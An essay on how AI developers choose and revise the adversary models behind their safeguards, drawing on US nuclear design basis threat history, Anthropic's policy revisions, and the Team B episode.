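A developer that changes its safeguards every time its estimate crosses a threshold may switch back and forth. Suppose the estimate for criminal groups has risen to 17% and the developer has added account checks. A quiet three months, with monitoring that staff still trust, lowers the estimate to 13%, just under the 14% threshold. Removing the checks would now reduce the expected loss by only about half a unit a year. If removing and later rebuilding them costs 3 units, removal saves more than that within a year only if the estimate is below about 9%. It would take three quiet three-month periods in a row for the estimate to fall that far from 17%.

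Stability also lets customers plan their work and lets staff compare one quarter with the next, because they measured both in the same way. When staff do change a filter, they can keep the old version running for a few weeks without letting it block anything, to see whether a rise in blocked requests came from attackers or from the new filter. Fewer revisions also give managers fewer chances to adopt a more reassuring adversary model just before a profitable launch.

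But stability is dangerous when attackers change faster than the developer does. If criminal groups start to dominate just after a review, the loss table gives a yearly loss of 85 units for filters alone and 35 for account checks. Each month of delay therefore adds about 4 units of avoidable loss, while a month of unnecessary checks adds less than 1, so waiting a year to be sure would be much worse than adding the checks too early.

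A developer can avoid much of this conflict by revising its probability estimates often and its safeguards less often. Staff could update the estimates whenever evidence arrives, and the person on duty could tighten a safeguard at once if a named indicator appears. Staff would loosen a safeguard only at a full review, and only if the estimate had fallen well below the threshold for adding it. The developer should keep the exact thresholds private, because an attacker who knew that nine quiet months would end the checks could wait until then to attack.

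## Who should set the adversary model?

Most AI companies decide for themselves when to change their adversary models. Each company pays for its own safeguards and loses customers when they block honest requests, but it bears only part of the harm if an attacker gets through.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of harm, a tenth of which would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguard is worth buying for society if the chance of the attack is above 1% a year, but for the developer only if it is above 10%. If the developer's staff put the chance at 3%, the easiest way to justify not buying the safeguard is to decide that the attacker is less capable than they thought. They can do this without lying, because evidence about attackers is often so thin that an honest analyst could defend either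 3% or 0.5%, and managers will find the lower figure easier to accept.

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar conflict since the 1970s, because private companies own most American nuclear power plants and pay the guards.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the one for commercial nuclear power plants, which it says has been in its regulations since 1979. The NRC's threat assessment staff study reports from the intelligence agencies and recommend changes, which the commissioners vote on.

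The public version, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed" who may arrive in one group or several, with automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers and the size of the bombs are secret.

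Inspectors test each plant with mock attacks, in which a professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. The team is limited to the number of attackers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant that passes has therefore shown it can stop that adversary, but it may still lose to a stronger one.

A 1967 rule exempts nuclear plants from having to defend against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", a phrase that NRC officials trace to fears that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. The government also takes the main responsibility for defending plants against attacks from the air. In 2021, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, published guidance recommending that every state divide responsibility this way. It advises each state to set a level of adversary capability above which the state takes primary responsibility, and to plan how its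 forces and the site's guards will work together.

The IAEA also recommends that officials first assess which adversaries exist and what they can do, and only later adjust the result for cost and other policy reasons. They should record why they excluded any adversary, and should never exclude one because the site's present defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove those defences. An AI developer could easily make that mistake by leaving novices out of its adversary model because its filters already stop them. Someone might later relax the filters because the adversary model doesn't include novices.

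### The 2006 review

The NRC strengthened its design basis threat in April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). It found the process generally logical, with one serious flaw: the threat assessment staff had collected the industry's comments on a draft while still analysing the intelligence.

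The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the violent insider. It said that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site between $1 million and $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and removed a number of the weapons, but kept the insider. The commissioners later removed two more weapons that the staff had recommended including, and allowed plants to reduce the insider threat by screening employees.

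NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. They said they had consulted the industry before finishing that analysis to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing it first. GAO also wanted explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The NRC answered that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, whose written votes already explained their decisions. GAO read the votes and found that the commissioners had used different criteria.

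GAO reported an "appearance" of industry influence on the staff, not proof of it. The staff's stated reason for choosing the smaller bomb, that terrorists had rarely used larger ones, may have been correct. But the staff made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. The Department of Energy, which also has sites that terrorists might sabotage to release radiation, used similar intelligence but included weapons in its design basis threat that the NRC left out.

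The NRC later assigned the first evaluation of industry comments to a different branch, according to GAO. In 2007, the NRC clarified that the "enemy" exemption covers attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, but this was much less than the weighted list of factors GAO had requested.

These protections can weaken again. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to end NRC-led mock attacks after 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will run the exercises while the NRC observes and chooses the target. An NRC official argued that this will make them more realistic because owners know their buildings best. The agency will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective", so that both sides concentrate on learning. Both reasons are sensible, but the changes also mean that the company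 under test will help plan the attack and that outsiders will find it harder to tell who failed.

In June the agency proposed a wider revision of its security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years while keeping plants adequately protected. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that owners could replace their armed responders with local police. It adds that the NRC has eliminated the security office created after 2001, where the threat assessment staff had worked, according to GAO. But it welcomes stronger protection for some reactor fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon.

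### Insiders at Anthropic

Anthropic revised its own adversary model on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections. Its ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

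Anthropic called this a minor revision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the standard as protection against thieves who do not work for a state, and leaves state-level thieves to a higher standard. That is a good reason to exclude an employee recruited by a foreign government, but not an employee who acts alone or for a criminal gang to steal a model's weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the new protections but objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He pointed out that the exclusion applied to any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic had not explained which systems those were or how many employees could reach them. The change was as minor as the company said if only a dozen people had access, but if half the staff did, the standard no longer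 covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it and judged whether it had met it, so an outsider can't tell whether it changed the footnote in order to pass. The timing doesn't show that it did. Correcting a promise is better than breaking it, and a company may notice a promise it can't keep when it rereads a standard before declaring that it meets it.

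The nuclear industry had also wanted the insider removed from the design basis threat. It estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The NRC kept the insider in and let plants reduce the danger through background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and yearly reviews by supervisors. Anthropic could similarly have kept sophisticated insiders in the standard and stated how much it expected its controls to reduce the risk.

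### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, divides safeguards into those the company will maintain whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, explains the division. Anthropic promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now only recommends security at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic also dropped language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

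The company gives two main reasons. First, the danger depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, even if it had, because deciding otherwise would have forced the company to buy very expensive protections or stop.

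Williams and Freund accept much of this. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and note that the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors did less. They would rather the company be honest about the limits than make a promise it would not keep, and they value its new public reports on risk. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they compare to grading its own homework.

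Anthropic's second reason is an unusually frank description of the conflict of interest. Its solution was to promise less, which made it easier to answer honestly whether a model had crossed the threshold. Another solution would be to keep the original promise and let someone else decide, which would remove the temptation to answer dishonestly.

The new division also leaves a gap in responsibility that nuclear security tries to avoid. The NRC excuses power plants from fighting a foreign army, a job the government has accepted. Nobody else has agreed to provide the protection against state-level thieves that Anthropic now only recommends. The policy can also lag behind the company's own decisions. Version 3.0 removed the old policy's references to cyber operations without explanation, less than four months before the company restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability.

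### Team B

Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee a better adversary model. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let panels of outside experts examine the agency's secret evidence about Soviet nuclear forces and write competing estimates. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, which assessed Soviet aims. The panel explained in its report that the organisers had picked people known for a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the CIA's.

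Team B, as the outsiders became known, made one good criticism, which was that CIA analysts were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did. The agency had also underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, so there was reason to check whether its analysts tended to understate the threat.

But Team B replaced one assumption with another. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested the navy might already have deployed one. CIA analysts later made the same error about Iraq's weapons. A CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B was pushing up figures that were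 already too high.

The panel members' conclusions also leaked to the press around the time Jimmy Carter was preparing to take office, and critics of arms control used them for years. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion.

If an AI company repeated the experiment with only reviewers who have publicly warned of catastrophe, or only those who have called such warnings exaggerated, it would learn little except what they already believed. A fairer exercise would include both groups, give them the same evidence and have them write down predictions that someone can check within a year. The reviewers should also estimate the burden on honest users, because people who don't bear that burden can easily recommend too many safeguards.

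### Comparing the options

| Who sets the adversary model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A team inside the company | Sees the company's logs and can act the same day | Its employer pays for every attacker it adds |
| External reviewers | Have less to gain from a release | See what the company shows them, and may want to be hired again |
| A government institute | Can use secret intelligence | Faces political pressure and may be unable to explain its reasons |
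| An industry body | Stops companies from competing by assuming weak attackers | Its members pay for the safeguards it recommends |
| Lawmakers | Bind companies that would rather do nothing | Change rules slowly and often leave the details to the company |

Company teams can change quickly. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (August 2026) repeated a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Whichever description is right, someone should be responsible for the whole adversary model, because one attacker may want help with both hacking and biology.

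External review is still narrow at Anthropic. Under version 3.0, an independent reviewer has to examine a risk report only if the company has removed a significant part of it and the model could do the work of large, leading research teams. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. This is an improvement because a reviewer who wants more work now has to satisfy the Trust as well as the managers. A separate outside check each year covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but Anthropic could follow them fully and still have a poor adversary model.

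Government institutes could fill the largest gap in what companies know. Anthropic has said that it has a limited understanding of threat actors partly because information is restricted. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test companies' models, largely by agreement with the companies, and both can consult security agencies. Neither has published anything like a design basis threat for AI. An institute could publish one that tells developers which attackers to plan for without revealing its sources.

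The industry has no common adversary model either, as the differences between the twelve policies in Zhang's survey show. Anthropic has proposed one in its recommendations, and has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better at a similar cost. Matching competitors could gradually raise standards, but it doesn't help when every company has left the same attacker out of its model.

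The law now requires more than it did when Anthropic changed its footnote. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. They must also seek independent evaluators for their models, with some exceptions. Developers that choose not to sign must still comply with the Act, which the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce in August 2026.

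California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and describe the attackers it plans for. Developers have a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. A minimum adversary model would reduce that problem by setting a list of attackers that developers could add to but not shorten.

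The best arrangement would probably give each part of the work to whoever has the least reason to distort it. A government institute would write the minimum list of attackers before anyone discussed costs. The developer would add attackers it had found in its logs, then publish which ones it could not stop and who, if anyone, had agreed to deal with them. External reviewers would test the safeguards against the whole list. The NRC's history suggests the arrangement would still need regular outside audits, since a regulator can also come to see the threat as its industry does.

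### How much to publish

Keeping the adversary model secret helps protect a site, but it also shields bad decisions from scrutiny. GAO noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to answer public doubts about whether its design basis threat was strong enough. The NRC compromises by publishing the kinds of attacker in its regulations and giving the numbers only to people who need them. GAO similarly produced public and classified versions of its review.

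AI developers could divide their adversary models in a similar way. They could publish the types of attacker they consider and their reasons for excluding any others, but keep exact figures private, such as the number of failed requests that leads to a ban.

Exclusions are the hardest part of an adversary model to publish, since attackers can learn from them where a company expects its defenses to fail. But publishing the insider exclusion gave very little to the people who could exploit it, because they already work at Anthropic and know far more about its controls than they could learn from a footnote. It also allowed Greenblatt to ask how many of them there were. If a developer can't stop a particular kind of outside attack, publishing that exclusion would help strangers, so the developer could tell its reviewers and a government institute at once, and the public after it has repaired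 the weakness.
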